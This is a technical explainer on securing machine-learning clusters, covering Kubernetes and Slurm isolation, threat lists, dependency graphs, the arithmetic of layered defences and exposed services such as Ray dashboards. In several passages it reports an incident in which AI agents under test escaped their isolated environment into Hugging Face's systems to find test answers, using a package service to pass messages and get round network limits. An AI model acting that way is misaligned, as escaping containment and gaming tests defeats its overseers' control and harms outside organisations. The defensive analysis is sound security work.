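# Layered security for machine-learning infrastructure: isolation, access control and monitoring

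## The parts of an ML platform and the boundaries between them

A machine-learning platform is the shared computing system on which an organisation trains and runs its models. It has machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), storage for data and finished models, a fast network, and software that assigns each user's programs to machines. Many people run code on the platform at once, and the same machines hold training data, valuable models and credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other systems). Securing the platform therefore means controlling what each program can reach.

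Organisations share these machines because GPUs are expensive to leave idle. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on job scheduling, reports that clusters serving many tenants have become the main place where deep learning happens. A tenant is a person, team or customer whose programs and data must stay apart from everyone else's. Operators commonly give each tenant a fixed quota. This makes allocation predictable, but other tenants cannot easily use an idle quota, and many single jobs are too small to fill a modern GPU. A growing number of schedulers therefore pack several jobs onto one GPU. When tenants share hardware this closely, keeping them apart depends on boundaries in software and hardware. Following one training job from submission to saved model shows where those boundaries are.

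### Clusters, nodes and the control plane

A cluster is a group of machines that one set of software manages as a unit. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node and has its own operating system. A workload is any program the platform runs for someone, such as a training job, a notebook, a model server or an agent. The control plane is the set of services that determine which workloads run on which nodes, and anyone who controls it controls every workload.

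The large majority of enterprises now run their GPU workloads on Kubernetes, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands*. Kubernetes is an open-source system for deploying, scaling and managing programs in containers. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes the API server as the core of the control plane. The API server receives requests to create or change anything in the cluster. The control plane also includes a scheduler, controllers that react to events, and a database called etcd that holds all the cluster's data. Every node runs an agent called the kubelet, which makes sure that the containers assigned to that node are running.

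The smallest thing Kubernetes runs is a pod: one or more containers that share a network address. Administrators sort pods and other objects into namespaces, named groups to which they can attach permissions, quotas and network rules. (The Linux kernel has a different feature of the same name.)

Slurm, the other common choice, comes from scientific computing and has a simpler structure. According to the *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, one central background program runs on a management node and another runs on each compute node. Users submit jobs to partitions, which work as queues, each with its own limits on job size, running time and who may use it.

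### One training job, boundary by boundary

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model on sixteen GPUs in two nodes. She submits her script from a notebook (a web page where she can write code and run it piece by piece), through a job service, or from a command line. On Kubernetes, the request goes to the API server, where the first boundary is a permission check. The server identifies who sent the request and checks it against rules about which identities may do what to which objects, usually using role-based access control (RBAC). Cloud providers add an outer check. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to the company's hosted version of Kubernetes, describes a separate system of policies that controls who may interact with clusters and nodes at all, leaving RBAC to control what they may do to the objects inside.

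Slurm also checks identity, but its secret key is more exposed. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* tells administrators to install MUNGE, a service that issues and verifies proofs of identity, and to put the same key on every node. Every machine that runs users' code therefore holds the key, and only that machine's file permissions stop users from reading it.

Next, a controller detects the new job and creates pods for it. The scheduler assigns each pod that has no node to one, based on the hardware it needs, the location of its data and possible interference from other workloads. The boundary at this step is between the control plane and the nodes that run the workloads. It is partly physical, because Kubernetes setup scripts typically start the control plane on one machine and run no user containers there, although the two may share nodes in small or development clusters. Permission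 checks at the API server again provide the rest of the boundary. *Multi-tenancy*, the Kubernetes project's guide to sharing a cluster, describes authorization as the most important kind of isolation in the control plane, because tenants who can alter each other's objects can also disable every other policy.

On the chosen node, the kubelet tells the container runtime to start the script in a container. The node's kernel, the core of its operating system, allocates memory and processor time, and other programs normally have to go through it to open a file, send data or use a device. A container is an ordinary process to which the kernel gives a separate view of the system, with its own files, process list and network address. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, classes containers as a form of operating-system virtualization. The boundary around a container is thus the node's kernel,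 which all ordinary containers on the node share.

Unlike a container, a virtual machine is a simulated computer with a complete operating system and its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that, with help from the processor, creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor, but one who takes over the kernel from inside a container controls the node and every other container on it. Security engineers call this a container escape. Some products combine the two approaches, such as Kata Containers, which are small virtual machines that behave like containers. Help Net Security reported that NVIDIA announced GPU support for them in March 2026.

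Some jobs run outside containers. On the Slurm cluster described in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026), notebooks always run in containers, but a command-line job that names no container image runs directly on the node. The operators accept this for what they call a "semi-trusted research cluster" and offer virtual machines for cases that need stronger isolation. The boundary between two jobs running directly on a node is the kernel's ordinary user permissions.

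So far the script has no GPU. A GPU driver is the software the operating system uses to control the chip, and part of it runs inside the kernel with the kernel's full privileges. According to the introduction to NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the driver has to be on the node itself. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the toolkit then connects the driver to the container. A low-level program called runC creates the container but, before starting it, calls a hook, which is a small program from the toolkit. The hook reads the container's configuration file to find out which GPUs the container should have, then calls another tool to insert those devices. The script starts only after this is done. If each job has whole GPUs to itself, the boundary is again the kernel, which controls which devices a container can open. If tenants share a chip, the boundary is in the driver or the GPU hardware,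 depending on how the chip is shared.

At every training step, the nodes running the two halves of the job exchange the corrections each has computed for the model. On the ordinary cluster network, a component called the network plugin gives each pod an address and connects it to the others. By default, every pod can reach every other, and the traffic is unencrypted. An administrator has to write a network rule to create a boundary between pods, and the rule has no effect if the installed plugin does not support it.

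Large training jobs usually need a faster network with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read and write another machine's memory without going through either kernel. Ordinary network rules are enforced in the kernel, so the network hardware and its drivers must keep tenants apart instead, and they may not do so. In *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) judged the existing software for Slingshot, a network fabric from the supercomputer maker HPE, unsuited to secure use by several tenants. They wrote an extension that grants each container access to the fabric separately, and they report minimal overhead.

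As it runs, the job reads training data and saves its weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. On Kubernetes, a pod gets storage through a claim. The claim belongs to a namespace, but the volume behind it belongs to the whole cluster and can outlive both the job and the namespace. If the weights go to cloud storage instead, the boundary is a permission check on the job's service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. Slurm does not automatically move data to the nodes. Files are kept on local disks or a shared file system, and the boundary is file ownership, which works only if every node has the same list of users.

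Encryption protects the saved file from anyone who steals a disk. Google Cloud also offers nodes that encrypt the contents of memory, which can keep the infrastructure's operator from reading the weights. Google Cloud acknowledges that these nodes do not protect against a flaw in the application or an authorised user with access to the node.

### How machine learning differs from other cluster work

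Engineers at an ordinary web company would recognise most of this path. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a vendor selling software as a service usually manages the workloads, and its customers cannot tell that Kubernetes is there. On an ML platform, however, users bring their own code. A training script pulls in packages from the internet, and the digital-humanities cluster lets users add Python packages to the standard images and save the result. Allowing only a fixed list of known programs would make the platform safer, but few researchers could use it.

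The GPU driver is privileged software from one vendor that runs on every node, and a good deal of other software has to be compatible with it. NVIDIA's *Validate Kubernetes for GPU Infrastructure with Layered, Reproducible Recipes* describes a full configuration for training on the company's Blackwell GPUs in Amazon's cloud, with up to 268 settings across 16 components. NVIDIA says that without recipes for such configurations, engineers upgrade one component and something else breaks. A security patch for the driver carries the same risk, so operators have a legitimate reason to delay it.

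Training jobs also run for a long time, and interrupting one can waste hours of work. A company can restart one web server while the other copies keep answering requests, but a training job across many nodes usually halts when one of them stops. It then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. If a job on 512 GPUs saves a checkpoint every two hours, killing it just before a save loses up to 1,024 GPU-hours of work. Some of these losses happen anyway, and *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a review of how cloud providers serve language models, treats hardware faults as an unavoidable part of running GPUs at this scale. Still, few operators will want a security tool to kill a month-long job on a suspicion, particularly when a failing chip could explain the same odd behaviour.

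The last difference is what the job produces. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry it in just under two minutes. The platform routinely makes such copies itself when it starts a model server. Starting one from nothing takes tens of seconds to minutes, which Noor and colleagues attribute to transferring weights and other state over the network and into the GPU. A thief with the same access might take no longer than that. The stolen copy contains the full result of the training run, and changing the passwords afterwards does not get it back.

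### Defence in depth

A bug or a wrong setting can make any one of these boundaries fail. Defence in depth means protecting one asset with several controls, so that the failure of one does not expose it. NIST's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* is broader and vaguer, describing a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across many layers of an organisation. Oman's official definition, which appears in Fraunhofer's collection of definitions, *Defence in Depth*, is closer to what an engineer means because it describes several layers that guard against the failure of a single component.

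Security controls prevent attacks, detect them or limit their damage. A permission check can prevent an attack by refusing a request, and a log can reveal a job reading files it has no reason to read. Prevention and detection help each other because layers also slow an intruder down, which leaves time to notice and respond, as EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* stresses. Controls that limit damage shrink the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach once a given component is compromised. Reserving certain nodes for one tenant does this, because an attacker who escapes from a container there finds only that tenant's containers and data on the machine.

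NIST divides the work slightly differently in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), its requirements for protecting sensitive government information, revised in May. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, lists the three components as an architecture that resists penetration, operations that limit damage, and resiliency. Detection is not a separate component. In the earlier edition, NIST assumed a well-resourced adversary who returns repeatedly and adapts to the defence, and it did not rely on keeping that adversary out.

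The number of layers can be misleading, however, because several may depend on the same component. On the researcher's two nodes, container isolation, the list of GPUs the container can open, local file ownership and usually the rules of the ordinary network all depend on the node's kernel. An attacker who takes over a node's kernel gets past all of these on that node at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The kubelet also needs permissions at the API server, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker could use them to reach other tenants' workloads on other nodes, even where every tenant has its own nodes. Using access to one machine or account to reach others is called lateral movement. Even a strict and correct access policy at the API server will let these requests through, because they come from an identity that it allows.

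## Listing the threats and what each control depends on

An operator choosing controls for a platform needs a threat model, a written account of what could go wrong. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes assets, possible adversaries, weaknesses, routes of attack and countermeasures in the threat model for a machine-learning system. The operator also needs to know what each countermeasure depends on, as the case of the kubelet's permissions shows.

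### Drawing up the threat list

Five things on a platform need protection. Model weights and training data are valuable in themselves. Credentials are valuable because they give access to other systems, which may include some far outside the platform. Computing time has a market price, and an intruder can run his own jobs on someone else's GPUs. The integrity of results is easy to overlook because nothing goes missing when an attacker alters the data or the weights, and the owner keeps using the model without knowing that its behavior has changed.

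Reading an asset, changing it and blocking its use are separate harms, usually called loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A control against one may not protect against another. For example, encrypting a saved model stops an attacker from reading it but not from deleting it.

An attacker may be an outsider with no account on the platform, a fellow tenant who can run any program inside their own workloads, or an insider, such as an administrator, whose job requires wide permissions. A malicious file or package is also a threat, even if its author never touches the platform, because a legitimate user brings it in and it runs with that user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) considers two people who might publish such a file on a model-hosting site, a malicious developer and a thief who has hijacked a respected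 maintainer's account. A rule that users may load models only from well-known authors helps against the malicious developer, but it doesn't block files from the hijacked account.

The remaining attacker is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this. The agents were trying to find the answers to their test, as OpenAI explained that August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

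The operator turns these lists into threats by pairing each attacker with each asset and writing down how the attacker could do harm. That gives 25 pairs, many of which involve the same route. A fellow tenant and a malicious package, for instance, could both reach another team's weights by escaping from a container. Merging the pairs that share a route leaves about eight threats.

| Threat | What happens | Assets most at risk |
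|---|---|---|
| Exposed service | An outsider reaches a notebook, dashboard or job service that accepts commands without a proper login | Computing time, credentials |
| Stolen credential | Someone uses the password, key or token of a real user or program | Whatever the credential opens |
| Container escape | A workload gains control of the node it runs on | Everything on the node |
| GPU leakage | One tenant reads another's data through a shared GPU or the links between GPUs | Weights, data |
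| Malicious package or model file | Hidden code runs when a user installs a package or loads a model | Credentials, data, computing time |
| Tampered data or weights | Someone alters training data or a saved model | Integrity of results |
| Insider misuse | A person with legitimate access copies or changes things for an illegitimate purpose | Weights, data |
| Misbehaving agent | An agent exceeds its task and works around or attacks the platform's limits | Credentials, other organisations' systems |

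A real attack often fits several rows. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an insider who uses compromised credentials to download weights directly from a company's model store. This attack involves both insider misuse and a stolen credential. The overlap does no harm, because the two rows lead to different questions about the defences. The first is how much a trusted person could take, and the second is whether anyone would notice a stranger using that person's credentials.

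A threat list should also name the parties its author trusts. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, trusts the chip makers and trusts the data centre not to tamper physically with the hardware. It does not trust the cloud provider's hypervisor, the Kubernetes control plane or even privileged staff at the company that owns the workload. Most platforms trust all three. The eight threats above leave out physical attacks and dishonest chip makers because few controls an operator can configure would stop either.

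### When a permission check protects an asset

An access rule protects an asset only if every path to the asset passes through the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. It applies during start-up, maintenance and recovery as well as in normal use, so a backup that anyone can read is a gap even if the live system is fully covered. Reusing an earlier access decision creates another gap. To save time, a storage service may issue a download link that works for an hour. If an administrator withdraws the user's permission after five minutes, the link still works for another 55 minutes.

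The US Air Force faced this problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Its main defence had been a barrier around the machine and all its users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that such a barrier gives no protection against a malicious user who already has an account. A tenant on an ML platform is in the same position as that user.

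The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson wrote that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security system and have to meet the same standards.

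The report applied this test to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system could not itself count as the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to test completely. Several teams of testers had already broken in.

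The Linux kernel would fail the same test. Its source code has tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of them. An operator who relies on containers therefore cannot prove that the kernel's checks always work, and has to plan for them to fail.

### A model registry with perfect permissions

A model registry is a service that keeps track of an organisation's models and controls who may download them. Suppose its permission check is perfect. The registry keeps the weights in a storage bucket, a named area of cloud storage with its own permissions. When a model server starts, it fetches the weights, saves a copy on the node's disk to make the next start faster, and loads them into GPU memory. There are now three copies, and the registry checks only the requests sent to it.

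Anyone with root access to the node (full administrator privileges on its operating system) can read the cached copy from disk. They can also access the model server's memory and, in ordinary deployments, the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) studies attackers who can extract a model's raw bytes from GPU memory, and argues that these bytes are useful to a thief because current software arranges them predictably. It also considers attacks from another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links. Hermes, an earlier attack it cites, reconstructed a model exactly without access to GPU memory, by recording traffic on the connection that carries data to the GPU.

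Anything that holds a storage credential can read the bucket directly. The registry must have one, and training jobs and backup programs often do too. The bucket's permission check can confirm that the credential is valid, but not that the registry approved the download.

The cluster administrator can reach all three copies. She can start a pod with the node's disk attached, run commands inside the model server's container, or look up the storage credential if the cluster stores it.

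None of these people has broken the registry's rules, and its log will have no record of them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching the registry for unusually large downloads, which would miss every one of these routes. It also recommends watching for jumps in outbound traffic, which is more likely to catch the theft because stolen weights usually have to leave over the network, whichever copy they came from.

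Even counting the copies can be difficult. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the models involved by 23 July. It then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. It also had to remove copies from where researchers had originally kept them.

### Drawing the dependency graph

A dependency graph makes these routes visible. The operator starts with the asset and asks what someone would have to control in order to read it. Each answer goes on the page with an arrow pointing to the asset, and then the operator asks the same question about each answer. The work stops at things that an attacker on the threat list could plausibly get, such as an ordinary user account or a flaw in the kernel. For the registry, the result looks like this, where an arrow means that whoever has the thing on the left can get the thing on the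 right:

```
registry permission    →  weights in the bucket (through the registry)
storage credential     →  weights in the bucket
root on the node       →  weights in the node's cache
root on the node       →  weights in GPU memory
root on the node       →  storage credential (if a program there uses it)
cluster administrator  →  root on the node
cluster administrator  →  storage credential (if the cluster stores it)
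kernel flaw            →  root on the node
```

If the operator crosses out the registry permission, the other seven arrows remain. Tightening the registry's rules therefore does little to protect the weights until the operator has also secured root access and the storage credential. The cluster administrator's account needs even more care because it gives access to both.

The graph should also include permissions to change permissions. An engineer who cannot read the bucket but can edit its access rules can give himself access to the weights in one step, and a list of who may read the bucket will not include him.

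The graph also shows when a new control adds less than it seems to. Suppose the operator encrypts the bucket, but the key service releases the key to anyone who presents the storage credential. A thief with that credential gets both the file and the key. The encryption still protects against a stolen disk, but not against this thief. *C8s* does remove some arrows, because it runs the workload in a protected area of the processor that the control plane and its administrators cannot read. It also adds an arrow from the chip maker, whose hardware now has to be sound.

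After listing the routes, the operator can write under each control what that control depends on. Anything that appears under several controls is a possible common cause of failure. The node's kernel is one, but others are easier to miss, such as one login service for the registry, the cluster and the cloud account, or one automated deployment system that can rewrite every configuration file.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

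*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each one. Three such layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 1,000.

Layering is attractive because mediocre controls are much easier to build than excellent ones. If their failures are independent, two layers that each fail one time in ten are as good as a single layer that fails one time in 100. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar figures to argue for combining AI safety techniques, since no single technique is reliable enough.

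Now add one event that defeats all three layers, such as a kernel flaw, and give it a chance of 2%. In the other 98% of cases the layers fail independently as before. The total is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%, some 21 times the original figure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, sets out the same reasoning for two barriers and warns that even a small common cause can dominate the total. Here a shared event with a chance of only one in 1,000 would already double it.

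| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.10% |
| Three layers, 2% shared cause | 2.10% |
| Four layers, 2% shared cause | 2.01% |
| Three layers, 1% shared cause | 1.10% |

Adding a fourth layer that depends on the same component barely reduces the chance that all the layers fail, while halving the chance of the shared failure almost halves it. The three layers are still worth having, because one layer alone would fail about 11.8% of the time with the same 2% chance of a shared failure.

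These figures are illustrative. Real failure rates are rarely known, and dependence between failures is even harder to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which again found many failures in common. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that independence between versions can't simply be assumed and that the real level of dependence is hard to assess. Buying two security products from different vendors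 therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail separately.

Operators without reliable numbers can still look for what their controls have in common. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that are likely to fail together because they share a purpose, a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. On an ML platform, the equivalents would be sharing a kernel version, GPU driver, update system or administrators.

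Nuclear engineers mostly worry about shared causes of failure that arise by accident, but an attacker looks for them. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) nevertheless defend using probability in security and apply lessons from reliability engineering. They discuss the common argument that duplicating a control is useless against a systematic attack unless the copies differ. That seems right for exact copies, because an attacker who knows how to get through one firewall can get through an identical one behind it. The Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's in London says that an attack must not be able to breach successive barriers in the same way.

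An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, then 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models very large numbers of AI-enabled attackers and concludes that small increases in the number or quality of layers may offset exponential growth in attacks. This fits the arithmetic if the layers are independent, because adding a layer that fails one time in ten offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. The added layer doesn't help if the attackers have all learned of a flaw in a component that every layer depends on.

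OpenAI's August report recommends that each security objective have "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, so that a group of agents would have to defeat them all at once. On the figures above, independence matters most. If overlapping controls share a cause of failure that occurs 2% of the time, they all fail about 2.1% of the time, and adding more controls with the same shared cause cannot bring that below 2%. An attacker can also often defeat controls one at a time, keeping what he gains from each. OpenAI's test environment had several controls, but the agents used a single package service both to exchange messages and to get around the limits on internet access.

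Controls probably cannot be completely independent on a platform where one company runs one cluster, so the practical aim is to make shared causes of failure few and unlikely. OpenAI says it now limits network access for high-risk workloads separately at the isolated environment and in the surrounding cluster. A flaw in the isolated environment should defeat only one of these limits. An administrator account that could change both would be a shared cause of failure. OpenAI says it is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries.

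## Closing network paths into and out of the cluster

Most routes in a dependency graph begin with a network connection. A thief can't use a stolen storage credential without being able to connect to the storage. An operator can close these paths in this order: find every service that accepts connections, take it off the public internet, require a login, block traffic between pods, and then allow the few connections that jobs need. Removing a public address can take minutes and blocks every outsider who would have used it, while writing good rules for traffic between pods may take weeks. The operator also needs separate rules for traffic leaving the cluster.

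### Taking inventory

An ML platform has many programs that listen for network connections, and several of them will run commands for anyone who connects.

| Service | What it offers | Who needs to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Job interface | Running code across the cluster | Users, after logging in |
| Notebook | Running code with its owner's permissions | The owner |
| Dashboard | Status, logs and sometimes job submission | Users and operators |
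| Metrics endpoint | Details of hardware and activity | The monitoring system |
| Kubernetes API server | Whatever the caller's permissions allow | Administrators, nodes, controllers |
| Kubelet | Logs from the node's containers, and commands inside them | The API server |
| Management controller | Power, firmware and remote screen of a server | Hardware staff |

A management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that works even when the server's operating system is off. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. Open management networks were one way the testers could see details of other tenants.

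The operator should take the inventory by listing the open ports on each node, to see what is running, and by scanning the organisation's addresses from outside, to see what a stranger can reach. Anything unexpected in either set of results is worth investigating.

Metrics endpoints are easy to overlook because they seem to publish only numbers. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that reports the temperature, memory use and errors of a machine's GPUs. Researchers at Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could reach the tool without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported on more than 12,000 different GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

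About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages. A stranger could crash the exporter by holding open enough requests to these pages to exhaust its memory. The operator would then lose GPU monitoring, and jobs on the machine might slow down. Lava's team first blamed the operators' settings, but then reproduced the problem in NVIDIA's unmodified container. The flaw's entry in a Spanish government database, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10. Users should upgrade to version 4.8.2 or later and keep the debugging pages switched off.

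Lava did not show that anyone could steal a model this way. The danger is mostly what an attacker can learn. The team also found 12,096 public servers where Node Exporter, a more general monitoring tool, reported on their high-speed network cards. Some gave exact kernel and firmware versions, so an attacker could look up which known flaws applied. The largest group was at the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park. A list of the provider's own services would have missed most of these tools because, according to the company, customers had installed them.

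AMD has had the same problem as NVIDIA. It confirmed that its metrics exporter accepted connections on every network interface by default, with no login. Operators should set such tools to listen only on a private interface and let only the monitoring system connect.

### Taking services off the internet

The next step is to give nodes only private addresses, which the public internet does not route, and to let users in through a gateway or a virtual private network. If the platform serves a model to the public, only the load balancer in front of it needs a public address. Many operators of the Ray framework skipped this step, and attackers took over their clusters.

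Ray is an open-source framework, developed by Anyscale, for running Python programs across many machines. Users can send commands through a job interface in its dashboard, and Ray runs them on the cluster. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending a command. Anyone who could send a request to the cluster's main node could run any code there, as Google Cloud warned its customers.

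The public catalogue of flaws lists this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Ray's maintainers dispute the entry because they see the job interface as a feature that works as intended, and Ray's 2024 documentation already instructed operators to keep its traffic on an isolated network. Ray's security guide states that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that Ray is meant to run trusted code on a safe network.

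In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reply that users often deploy Ray without heeding this warning. They add that the maintainers' position leaves users with no patched version to install, even though their security scanners may report the flaw. Both work for Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, so they have a commercial interest. But they concede much of the maintainers' case, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed."

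No patch can remove the ability to run code from a service built for that purpose. But if the network is the only protection, a single wrong firewall rule can give an outsider control of the whole cluster.

The first known attacks ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Oligo, which named the campaign ShadowRay, found that attackers had compromised thousands of servers. The attackers used these servers to mine cryptocurrency and to steal credentials and data from running AI workloads.

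In November 2025 Oligo reported a new campaign by different attackers, which it called ShadowRay 2.0 and thought might have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs through exposed dashboards, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every working node. They needed no further flaw to move between nodes, because Ray is designed to spread work across them. They looked for machines with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each. Renting an eight-GPU machine at that rate costs roughly $580 to $770 a day, though the attackers may earn much less by mining cryptocurrency on it.

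The attackers also tried to stay hidden by limiting their jobs to about 60% of a cluster's processors and naming their programs after ordinary system processes. On one cluster, the miner held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were distributing their software from its competitor GitHub. GitHub removed that copy on 17 November, which delayed them by less than a day.

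The scale of the problem is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another. An exposed server is one that answers a scan from outside, and they say that only a portion of these were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth is also uncertain, because they recall only a few thousand exposed servers in their original research but call 200,000 a tenfold increase in a chart caption, which would mean about 20,000 earlier.

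Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* reports more than 5,000 infected nodes. That would be about 2% of the exposed servers, so the infection and exposure counts can both be right. A reasonable reading is that a scan found some 200,000 addresses, including an unknown share of decoys, and that attackers took over several thousand machines.

### Putting authentication in front

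A private address does not protect a service from people and programs already inside the network, such as another tenant or the web browser on an employee's computer. A flaw listed as CVE-2025-62593 let attackers use such a browser to reach Ray clusters that were not public.

Browsers normally prevent a web page from controlling a service that belongs to another site. DNS rebinding gets around this protection. After a developer opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker changes the site's DNS record, which maps its name to a network address, so that the name points to a private address, such as that of the developer's own machine. The browser lets the page send requests there because the name hasn't changed. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking the header in which a browser identifies itself, but Firefox and Safari allowed a page to change that header. Visiting a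 malicious page could therefore give an attacker control of a developer's Ray cluster, even behind a firewall. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but by August 2026 attackers were reportedly exploiting it, presumably on older versions.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that up to version 2.53.0 the dashboard blocked browser requests to create or change things but not to delete them. A web page could still delete jobs or shut down a running model service. Version 2.54.0 fixed this flaw.

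Ray now has built-in authentication, which is a better defence than trying to recognise browsers. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced it on Anyscale's behalf three days after Oligo's report. The cluster's operator creates a token, a long secret string, and Ray rejects any request without it. A page using DNS rebinding would not have the token, because the browser stores it under the dashboard's address and does not send it to other sites.

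However, authentication was off by default when it was first released in version 2.52.0, although Saglam called that release "an opt-out". The security company Miggo lists the default as a separate flaw, CVE-2025-34351. Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave "disabled" as the default in May 2026. According to Ray's later documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters that run on a single machine, but if an operator starts one from the command line and no token exists, Ray gives a warning and starts it unprotected. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, and Ray will not start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. An operator with an older cluster should check both its version and its setting.

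The token is a fairly weak control. Everyone who uses the cluster has the same one, so Ray cannot tell users apart or give them different permissions. The token never expires, and anyone who can watch the network can copy it unless the operator encrypts the traffic. Most of Ray's internal services go through shared code that checks the token automatically, but developers have to add the check by hand to each new web service. If they forget, the service will accept requests without checking the token, which breaks the rule of complete mediation.

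Operators can get separate identities in other ways. Ray 2.55 and later can use Kubernetes' own permission system. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a commercial ML platform, automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster a user creates.

For notebooks, dashboards and other services with weak logins, the usual solution is a proxy that checks each user's identity before forwarding the request. The service must refuse connections that don't come through the proxy. At one GPU provider, Nanos and colleagues had access to a monitoring dashboard that was meant to show each tenant only its own data. The dashboard queried its database with a key that could read every tenant's records, and filtered them by tenant only in the display. When the testers queried the database directly, they got logs and measurements from banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

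### How a NetworkPolicy works

By default, an attacker who controls one pod can connect to every other pod. A Kubernetes object called a NetworkPolicy restricts these connections. It selects pods by their labels, short tags such as `team: vision`, and lists the connections those pods may receive, the connections they may make, or both.

A pod that no policy selects can receive and make any connection. Once a policy selects it for incoming traffic, it can receive only the connections that some policy allows, and outgoing traffic works the same way. Standard policies cannot forbid a particular connection. They only add permissions, so one broad policy can undo a careful set of narrow ones. The following policy selects every pod in a namespace and allows nothing in or out:

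```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: training-a
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

The operator then adds policies that allow the connections jobs need. If the sending pod's outgoing traffic and the receiving pod's incoming traffic are both restricted, both pods' policies must allow the connection. Replies on an allowed connection are permitted automatically.

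The API server only stores the policy. To enforce it, the network plugin runs a program on each node that looks up the current addresses of the pods the policy selects and sets up filters for them, usually in the node's kernel. If the plugin has no such program, the API server still accepts the policy and lists it as normal, but the policy blocks no traffic. Flannel, a simple and popular plugin, does not enforce policies on its own. The only reliable check is to start a pod in another namespace and attempt a connection that the policy should block.

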